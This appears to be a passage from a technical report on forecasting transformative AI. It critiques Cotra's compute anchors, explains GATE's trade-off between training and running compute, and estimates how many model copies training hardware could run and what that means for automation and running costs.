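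Hilton and colleagues show how to include the environment's compute in the training total. If the environment takes as much compute per step as a model with N_e parameters, the total for a model with N parameters is proportional to (N + N_e) times the number of steps. Leaving out an environment that uses as much compute as the model understates the total by a factor of two, or only 0.3 orders of magnitude. They also find that training a model that uses much less compute than its environment is usually inefficient, since a larger model would learn more from each compute-intensive step. Omitting the environment's compute therefore probably matters little for the neural network anchors.

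The evolution anchor is more sensitive to the compute needed to simulate surroundings, because simulating its animals takes so little. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed surroundings that took 10¹¹ FLOP/s to simulate, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Simpler surroundings might work as well, but nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence. This uncertainty makes the anchor less reliable as an upper limit.

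### Which inputs failed

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Alexander's 2026 review concludes that this now looks about twenty years too late, and that most of the error came from the forecast of growth in effective compute rather than the estimate of how much compute training would need. He relies on a report card by John Crox, which compares Cotra's assumptions and those of Tom Davidson's later takeoff model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

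Both forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. They left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods. They expected it to make compute about 30% more effective each year, but the actual improvement was about 200%, or a factor of three.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly. Alexander cites later research showing that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. Cotra acknowledged that she spent less time on the rate of progress than on any other main part of her forecasting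 model.

A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Alexander puts the gap between 2020's models and the goal at about twelve orders of magnitude. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, closing that gap takes 22 years, which gives 2042. At 10.7-fold growth it takes 12 years, which gives 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow as spending approached 1% of a large country's GDP. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives 2030.

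None of this confirms the step from running compute to training compute. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model, so the twelve orders of magnitude are still an assumption.

Alexander does think the horizon estimates were off. He argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which rules out the short-horizon anchor, and that few projects need an uninterrupted horizon of years. But his evidence comes from the research group METR, whose "time horizon" measures an amount of human labour, not how long an AI can work by itself (METR, 2026). Cotra's horizon is instead how long a model must run during training to get one useful signal. A model trained on one-token signals can do tasks that take a person hours, so METR's results don't show which horizon a transformative model needs.

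The short-horizon anchor hasn't had a real test either. OpenAI's final training runs in 2025 used perhaps 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If training methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, that is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, still less than a thirtieth of the 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP that the formula gives for a one-second horizon.

He also argues that the horizon matters little on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's median comes out about the same with only the medium-horizon anchor, because the higher and lower anchors cancel out. But it still matters which anchor is right, since the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, or about seven years of growth even at 10.7-fold a year.

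### When the threshold becomes a curve

Cotra's method treats F as a fixed property of a transformative model, so each set of assumptions gives a single amount of training compute. With reasoning models, running compute no longer determines a single amount of training compute, because a developer can give the same model more running compute by letting it work longer.

In Cotra's formula, a system that takes ten times as much compute to run has ten times as many parameters and takes about 60 times as much compute to train. A reasoning model uses extra running compute to generate more tokens with the same parameters, and its developer may need less training compute to reach the same ability. Higher running compute can therefore raise or lower the training estimate, and a forecaster has to know whether it comes from more parameters or more tokens.

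*GATE* makes the trade-off explicit. It combines training compute and running compute into one measure of ability:

ability = C × ι^(1/m)

Here C is the compute in the largest training run, in effective FLOP, and ι (iota) is how many times the usual running compute the model spends on a task. The exponent contains m, the number of orders of magnitude of running compute that replace one order of magnitude of training. GATE takes m to be between 1 and 2, from the measurements that Villalobos and Atkinson collected. Suppose a task needs 10³¹ FLOP of training at the usual running compute. The combinations that would also be enough are:

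| Running compute on the task | Training compute if m = 1 | Training compute if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| 10 times as much | 10³⁰ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 100 times as much | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |

In the last row, at 10.7-fold growth, the first system that can do the task arrives one to two years earlier. But that system uses 100 times as much compute each time it does the task, so it may be too expensive for most purposes. Forecasts therefore need at least two dates instead of one, the first for when a system can do the task at any price and the second for when it can do so cheaply.

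GATE caps ι because the trade-off holds only over a limited range. If a model can't do a task even at the cap, only more training will help, so training estimates still matter when models can think for longer. Longer thinking could lower Cotra's estimates by one or two orders of magnitude, much less than they vary across her horizon lengths.

### How current models handle it

GATE simulates an economy that divides its compute between training AI, which widens the range of tasks it can do, and running it, which determines how much of each task it does. Extra thinking is optional for each task, so hard tasks can use 100 times the usual running compute while easy ones use no more than usual. Cotra's formula cannot represent this variation between tasks.

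GATE still simplifies the curve. It applies a single m to every task and every level of ability until ι reaches its cap, although measured exchange rates vary with both. GATE also doesn't solve Cotra's original problem. The amount of compute needed to automate all tasks is a setting that users can change, so the model can be used to work out what follows from an estimate like hers, but not to check whether the estimate is right.

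GATE is also generous about the size of the largest training run, because it adds all the compute allocated to training over time into one continuously growing run. Epoch AI justifies this by arguing that compute grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total, and that developers now train in many overlapping stages. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that GATE allocates about 90% of compute to training in 2024 and 2025, and suggests that this may include experiments. Final training runs probably take only about 5% of OpenAI's compute. If only those runs count, 90% is too high by a factor of nearly 20, which is equivalent to a little over a year of growth in effective compute.

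*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also finds that GATE's allocation differs substantially from the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project. The project's forecasters also use a different measure of what a system needs, the length of the tasks it can handle. According to Astral Codex Ten, they guessed that AI systems would begin serious self-improvement once the systems could handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months, though the equivalent on METR's scale might be quite different.

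A forecast that states its requirement as a task length doesn't need a brain estimate, a horizon or a step from running compute to training compute. It also doesn't need to choose a point on the tradeoff between the two, because a system can meet the requirement through more training or longer thinking. But extending the trend in task length assumes that both will keep contributing. METR's time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, and Alexander dates a jump in their growth to 2024, when developers began to use much more running compute per task. If longer thinking reaches a limit like the one in GATE, the trend could slow even while training compute keeps growing at the same rate. Task length also doesn't measure how much compute the system uses, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate of running compute to work out how many copies a developer could run.

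## How many copies can the training hardware run?

If chips are equally efficient at training and running a model, a cluster that trains a compute-optimal model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months can then run roughly 550,000 copies of it, each processing 10 tokens a second. Overtraining raises that number, while low utilisation and long reasoning can reduce the copies' combined output to that of a few thousand people. Published estimates range from 300,000 to 10 trillion copies, mainly because forecasters assume very different ratios of training compute to running compute.

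### The formula

During training, the cluster processes D tokens in T seconds and does 6N FLOP for each of them, so it sustains 6ND/T FLOP/s. A running copy that handles r tokens per second uses 2Nr FLOP/s. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

copies = 3D / (T × r)

The model's size cancels out, as it did in the ratio 3D, so the number of copies is 3D divided by the product of the training time and the tokens each copy handles per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter uses D = 1.83 × 10¹³ tokens. If training takes 10⁷ seconds (116 days) and each copy handles 10 tokens a second, the training hardware can run 5.5 × 10¹³ / 10⁸, or about 550,000, copies.

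Under the 20-to-1 rule, D grows as the square root of training compute, and so does the number of copies:

| Training compute | Training tokens | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10¹² | 55,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 550,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.5 million |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 55 million |

The training hardware can therefore run more copies of a model that takes more compute to train, even though each copy takes more compute to run. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* makes this point and estimates that a model trained by the 20-to-1 rule on a large fraction of the world's chips at the time could generate at least 20 million tokens per second with its training budget. If the training run took four months, the formula implies training compute of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

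T is in the formula only because D/T measures how fast the cluster works. Training the same model for twice as long on the same cluster doubles both D and T, so the number of copies doesn't change. Spreading the same training over twice the time needs a cluster half the size, which can run half as many copies.

The choice of r is somewhat arbitrary, and the number of copies depends on it. At 100 tokens per second per copy, the cluster in the example runs 55,000 copies instead of 550,000, but it handles 5.5 million tokens per second either way.

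### From copies to workers

If the chips average 30% utilisation in training and 5% when generating text, the number of copies falls sixfold, to about 91,000. But agents also read a lot of text, and chips can process input almost as efficiently as they train. If nine tenths of the tokens are input processed at 30% utilisation, the average token takes 1.5 times as much machine time as it would if all tokens were processed at that rate, and the cluster can run about 365,000 copies.

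Overtraining increases the number of copies the training hardware can run. With 10²⁶ FLOP and 1,000 tokens per parameter, which is close to Beam's ratio, a developer gets a model with about 130 billion parameters, and the cluster can run 3.9 million copies of it. Those copies are less capable than the compute-optimal model. The half-size version of Chinchilla allows a comparison at equal ability. It trains on 2.6 times as many tokens as the original, and its training hardware can run 2.6 times as many copies. Halving the model's size doubles the number of copies, and the rest of the increase comes from the cluster, which must be 1.3 times as large to finish training in the same time.

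For Beam, the formula gives 3.8 million copies on the pretraining cluster, or more than 600 per chip. The chips would not have enough memory for that many long conversations, since the chip in the earlier example could hold only 154 conversations of 10,000 tokens.

The largest correction is for how many tokens a model needs to do a given amount of work. At 10 tokens per second, a copy produces 36,000 tokens an hour. If it needs 3.6 million tokens to do what a person does in an hour, it takes 100 hours, so 100 copies do the work of one person. But copies can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

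Applying these corrections one after another to the 10²⁶ FLOP example gives:

| Correction | Running total |
|---|---|
| Compute-optimal model, equal utilisation | 550,000 copies |
| 1,000 training tokens per parameter | 3.9 million copies |
| 5% utilisation when generating, 30% in training | 650,000 copies |
| 100 hours of running for one hour of human work | the output of 6,500 people |
| Running day and night | the output of 28,000 people |

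Nobody has a good general figure for the fourth row. It varies enormously between tasks, and for some tasks a model needs far less time than a person. For forecasting how much work AI systems could do, an estimate of this figure would be more useful than a better estimate of the number of copies.

### Why published counts differ so much

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI system could use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The estimate uses inputs from Cotra's framework, in which training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the training compute could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated that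 number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. It includes the claim that the resources used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. (In the same essay he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but that is a thought experiment about national security and not a calculation from compute.)

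*Counting AGIs* quotes a lower estimate, that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words a second. The highest estimate is from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He calculates that by the time developers can train AGI, there will be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it. By AGI he means AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

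These estimates can be compared by dividing the training compute by the compute per second that one copy needs to work at human speed. This gives the number of seconds of human-speed work that the training compute could support. Dividing that number by the length of the training run in seconds gives the number of copies the training cluster could run at once. The table assumes four months of training where an estimate doesn't include a length.

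| Estimate | Copies | Seconds of human-speed running bought by the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, quoted in *Counting AGIs* | 300,000 | 3 × 10¹² |
| Formula, 10²⁶ FLOP | 550,000 | 5.5 × 10¹² |
| Amodei | millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ per million copies |
| Karnofsky | about 300 million, for a year | 10¹⁶ |
| Davidson | about 10 trillion | 10²⁰ |

The GPT-4 estimate fits the formula well. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives 10¹³ as a rough, typical number of training tokens for models at GPT-4's level. If training takes four months and each copy runs at 13 tokens (10 words) per second, the formula gives about 225,000 copies.

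Karnofsky's count is higher partly because he assumes 10,000 times as much training compute as in the 10²⁶ FLOP example, which raises the number of copies 100-fold under the square-root relation. The rest of the difference comes from his low figure for the compute needed to run each copy. A compute-optimal model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP would need 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to handle 10 tokens per second, 18 times as much as he assumes. Using this higher requirement would reduce his count from 300 million copies to about 17 million.

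His lower figure could be right, because Cotra's framework allows training to take much more compute than the 20-to-1 rule implies. A longer horizon raises training compute without changing the compute needed to run a copy. Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running, both with 2020 algorithms. In Cotra's formula, those two numbers correspond to a horizon of nearly two days. A four-month training run of that size needs 10²⁹ FLOP/s, which is enough to run 10¹³ copies. Uncertainty about horizon length therefore makes the number of copies uncertain by the same factor.

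Amodei doesn't give a calculation, but the formula shows what he would have to assume. If a million copies each handle 50 tokens per second, ten times human reading speed, then the training data D for a four-month run has to be about 170 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times what OpenAI's final runs in 2025 probably used in total. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, it takes only 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If utilisation were six times lower in running than in training, both figures would be 36 times higher, because the number of copies grows only as the square root of training compute. Running a million copies of an overtrained model at the bottom of his speed range looks feasible by 2027, but running several million at 100 times human speed would take a much larger cluster or much more efficient software.

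Multiplying Amodei's number of copies by their speed gives tens or hundreds of millions of human-speed workers, close to Karnofsky's number. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, since Karnofsky's training run is at least 100 times larger than the bottom of Amodei's range would require.

Other estimates count different hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, mostly on specialised chips and after large gains in efficiency. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) compares the tokens that AI systems process in a day with the tokens a person effectively reads, thinks and writes. It estimates about 7 million digital workers, on the tasks that AI could already do. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* uses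 memory instead of arithmetic, and estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. A developer with a tenth of that memory could run 3 to 17 million frontier agents, so the memory-based estimate is also in the millions.

### The count in a forecast of automation

Davidson's model is the most detailed attempt to work out what the copies would do. It simulates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In the model, automating a set of tasks requires a capable enough system and enough compute to run it in place of everyone who does those tasks. His definition of AGI requires only the capability, so a single copy would qualify.

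His best guess is that training an AI to do all tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training one to do 20% of them would take 10³² FLOP. As the largest training run grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some of the research that improves chips and software, which speeds up growth further. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about five years with his best-guess inputs. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median is about three years.

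The compute needed to run AI rarely limits automation in these simulations. Requiring enough copies usually changes the result by less than a year, which is expected if 10 trillion copies are available to replace a few billion people. Extra copies also have diminishing value. In a simplified version of the model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). People move to the remaining tasks and get more done on each, and AI at least matches that output per task on the automated ones. With unlimited copies, the multiplier rises to at most 1/(1 − x)³, because the tasks that still need people limit output. If AI automates half of all tasks, just enough copies would double output and unlimited copies would raise it eightfold.

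Physical equipment limits output even after AI can do every cognitive task. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that an unlimited number of AGIs, with no additional equipment, would raise world output about sixfold and speed up research on chips about 100-fold. If the estimated number of AI copies is very large, a 1,000-fold error in it may therefore have little effect on the economy.

Abundant running compute also gives developers a way to reach full automation earlier. In Davidson's example, a developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what is needed to train AGI, and then runs it with enough compute for 100 billion AGIs. If the weaker model needs 100 times as much compute to do the same work, it still produces as much as a billion AGIs. Davidson thinks using more running compute in this way could shrink the necessary training run by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including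 this effect in his forecasting model brings full automation forward by about five years.

Davidson makes an exception for AGI that takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, because there may then not be enough copies to speed up research much. A four-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs a cluster that sustains 10²¹ FLOP/s, and if each copy uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, that cluster can run 100,000 copies. This is not many more than the tens of thousands of people Davidson counted as working on software for frontier AI.

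The exception could apply even if the training requirement with 2020 algorithms is high. Davidson treats better software as equivalent to more compute, both for training AI and for running it. Suppose that better methods reduce the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP. If they also reduce the compute needed to run each copy by a factor of a million, the training hardware can still run 10 trillion copies. If each copy still needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the number falls to 10 million. Research that improves models of a fixed size would reduce only the training requirement, while research that lets smaller models match larger ones reduces both requirements. Running compute is rarely a constraint in Davidson's model largely because he assumes that training and running become more efficient together.

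Another weakness is that the model calculates the training compute for every level of automation from only two numbers, the requirement for 100% automation and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%. Suppose new evidence suggests that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, while the requirement for 20% stays at 10³². The model then lowers the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of about 12, although the evidence was only about hard tasks. In the model, investors start investing heavily in AI once it can automate 6% of tasks, and this change makes that happen about two and a half years earlier.

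The model also treats its inputs as independent, though some of them probably move together. For example, if businesses find it expensive to fit AI into their work, they may buy only systems that are cheap to run. Developers could then make much less use of the trade-off between training and running compute, even if it works technically. Users who change one input at a time won't see effects like this, though Davidson's result that copies will be abundant is more robust than his dates.

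### Increasing returns

In Davidson's simplified economy, human work eventually limits how much more copies can add. Epoch AI considers only compute and gives a reason why output could grow faster than the number of chips. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so better training makes every copy more productive. A company that doubles its chips can both train a better model and run twice as many copies.

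Epoch AI's argument uses two assumptions about output f, where T is training compute and I is running compute:

- With the same training compute, doubling running compute doubles output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
- A developer can reduce training compute by a factor of x and keep the same output by increasing running compute by a factor of x^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

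If x equals T, the second assumption gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or by four if c is 1. Epoch AI illustrates this with four cases:

| Case | Training compute | Running compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| B | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 |
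| C | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 |

Case C requires a larger improvement in the model than it seems to. If the developer follows the 20-to-1 rule, doubling training compute produces a model that needs 1.4 times as much compute per token to run, so the same running compute supports 29% fewer copies. Total output then doubles only if each copy produces about 2.8 times as much as a copy of the old model. If the developer instead uses the extra compute to train a model of the same size on more text, the number of copies doesn't change and each needs to produce twice as much.

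Epoch AI shows that the result holds even if developers can trade training compute against running compute only while the ratio between them stays within fixed limits, because developers can increase both together. But returns can't keep increasing forever, because the compute needed to produce a token would eventually fall below one FLOP, which is impossible. At some point more training stops helping with a given kind of work, and after that output grows only in proportion to running compute.

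Epoch AI also applies the argument to an imaginary economy in which AI makes computer chips and reinvests all of them. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute also doubles, so if c is 1, the stock's percentage growth rate doubles too.

The first assumption is the weak point. Epoch AI sets aside how extra output affects prices, and doubling the copies doesn't double the value if customers run out of work for them or if the copies have to wait for equipment and human decisions. Davidson's model is more realistic on this point. In it, unlimited copies raise output only eightfold when half of all tasks are automated. Increasing returns seem most plausible for work that is almost entirely computing and has plenty of demand, such as some software research, and least plausible for the economy as a whole.

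### Fewer and more expensive copies

All these counts depend on how much compute a copy needs to match a person, and reasoning models have made that figure less certain. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord argues that if developers reach a new level of ability by using 100 times as much compute per task to run the model, the training hardware can run only a hundredth as many copies, which reduces the model's immediate effect on the world.

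Ord's rule of thumb is that one order of magnitude of running compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so running a model for 100 times as long is worth about as much as 25 times the pretraining. A developer who did the extra pretraining instead would have a model five times as large, and the bigger cluster that trained it could run five times as many copies as before. A developer who relied on longer running could run only a hundredth as many copies as before, so the first developer could run 500 times as many copies as the second. The larger cluster accounts for a factor of about 25, and on equal hardware the first developer could still run 20 times as many.

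Ord also expects the first human-level systems to be expensive to use, perhaps more expensive than employing people. In the 10²⁶ FLOP example, one copy running at 10 tokens per second needs 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or a little over a third of an H100 at 5% utilisation. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the copy costs about 73 cents an hour. If the model needs 100 hours to do an hour of human work, that hour of work costs $73, about as much as many professionals charge. At ten times that price, only very valuable work would justify using the model. Ord sees a benefit in this, because researchers could study such systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they transformed society.

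Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that the compute used to run a model on each task has also risen because models now complete larger tasks. A model that uses 100 times as many tokens on a task that would take a person 100 times as long uses no more tokens per hour of human work, so the number of workers it can replace stays the same. Ord's hundredfold reduction applies only when the model uses more compute for the same amount of work. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably hasn't come from using more compute in this way. If so, the loss of copies is smaller than the growth in tokens per task suggests.

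### How long would the shortage last?

Running costs have been falling very quickly, which makes high initial costs matter less. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, then at the faster rate the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

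One of Epoch AI's measurements uses FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

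Larger collections of prices support the trend. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled what they describe as the largest dataset so far of the prices of running benchmarks. They found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen rapidly on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had needed more expensive models. The latter finding supports Ord's point about the first systems to reach a new level. In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 per year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

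At these rates, the time needed to make up for high running costs is:

| Yearly fall in cost | To make up a factor of 10 | To make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 13 times | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

Prices can fall even if existing hardware can't run any more copies, for example because chips get cheaper or developers accept lower profits. In the FrontierMath example, the number of problems that a fixed cluster could attempt might have grown by a factor of anywhere from less than three to nearly nine, depending on how much of the higher price per token reflected a larger model.

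But developers also keep adding hardware. Suppose the compute needed for a given task falls threefold per year, which is slower than any of the measured price declines, and a developer's fleet quadruples each year, as OpenAI's has. The number of copies the developer can run then grows 12-fold per year, enough to make up a hundredfold shortage in a little under two years.

Progress may be slower on real work than on benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, and that below some minimum size a model probably can't be a good general agent. So the fastest price declines may overstate how soon a cheap model can replace an expensive one at a whole job.

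Competition for chips could also keep prices high for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with long texts. The researchers expect the shortage to raise the price of the most capable models for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller ones. They also expect efficiency gains to let those smaller models quickly match today's best.

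For any particular level of ability, the evidence suggests that a hundredfold shortage of copies would last about two to three years and a tenfold shortage about one year. New abilities would keep arriving at high prices, so the most capable systems could still be scarce at any given time.

A two-year delay would be short compared with the time most businesses need to reorganise around a new technology. It would matter more if the first copies work on AI research, because Davidson expects them to speed up that research enough for AGI to lead to much more capable systems in less than a year. In the 10²⁶ FLOP example, a hundredfold reduction cuts the equivalent of 550,000 workers to 5,500, before any loss of utilisation. That is fewer than the tens of thousands of people he counted in the field. A shortage on that scale could slow the research considerably during the period in which he expects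 it to accelerate most, although a developer could still assign all 5,500 to its most valuable projects.
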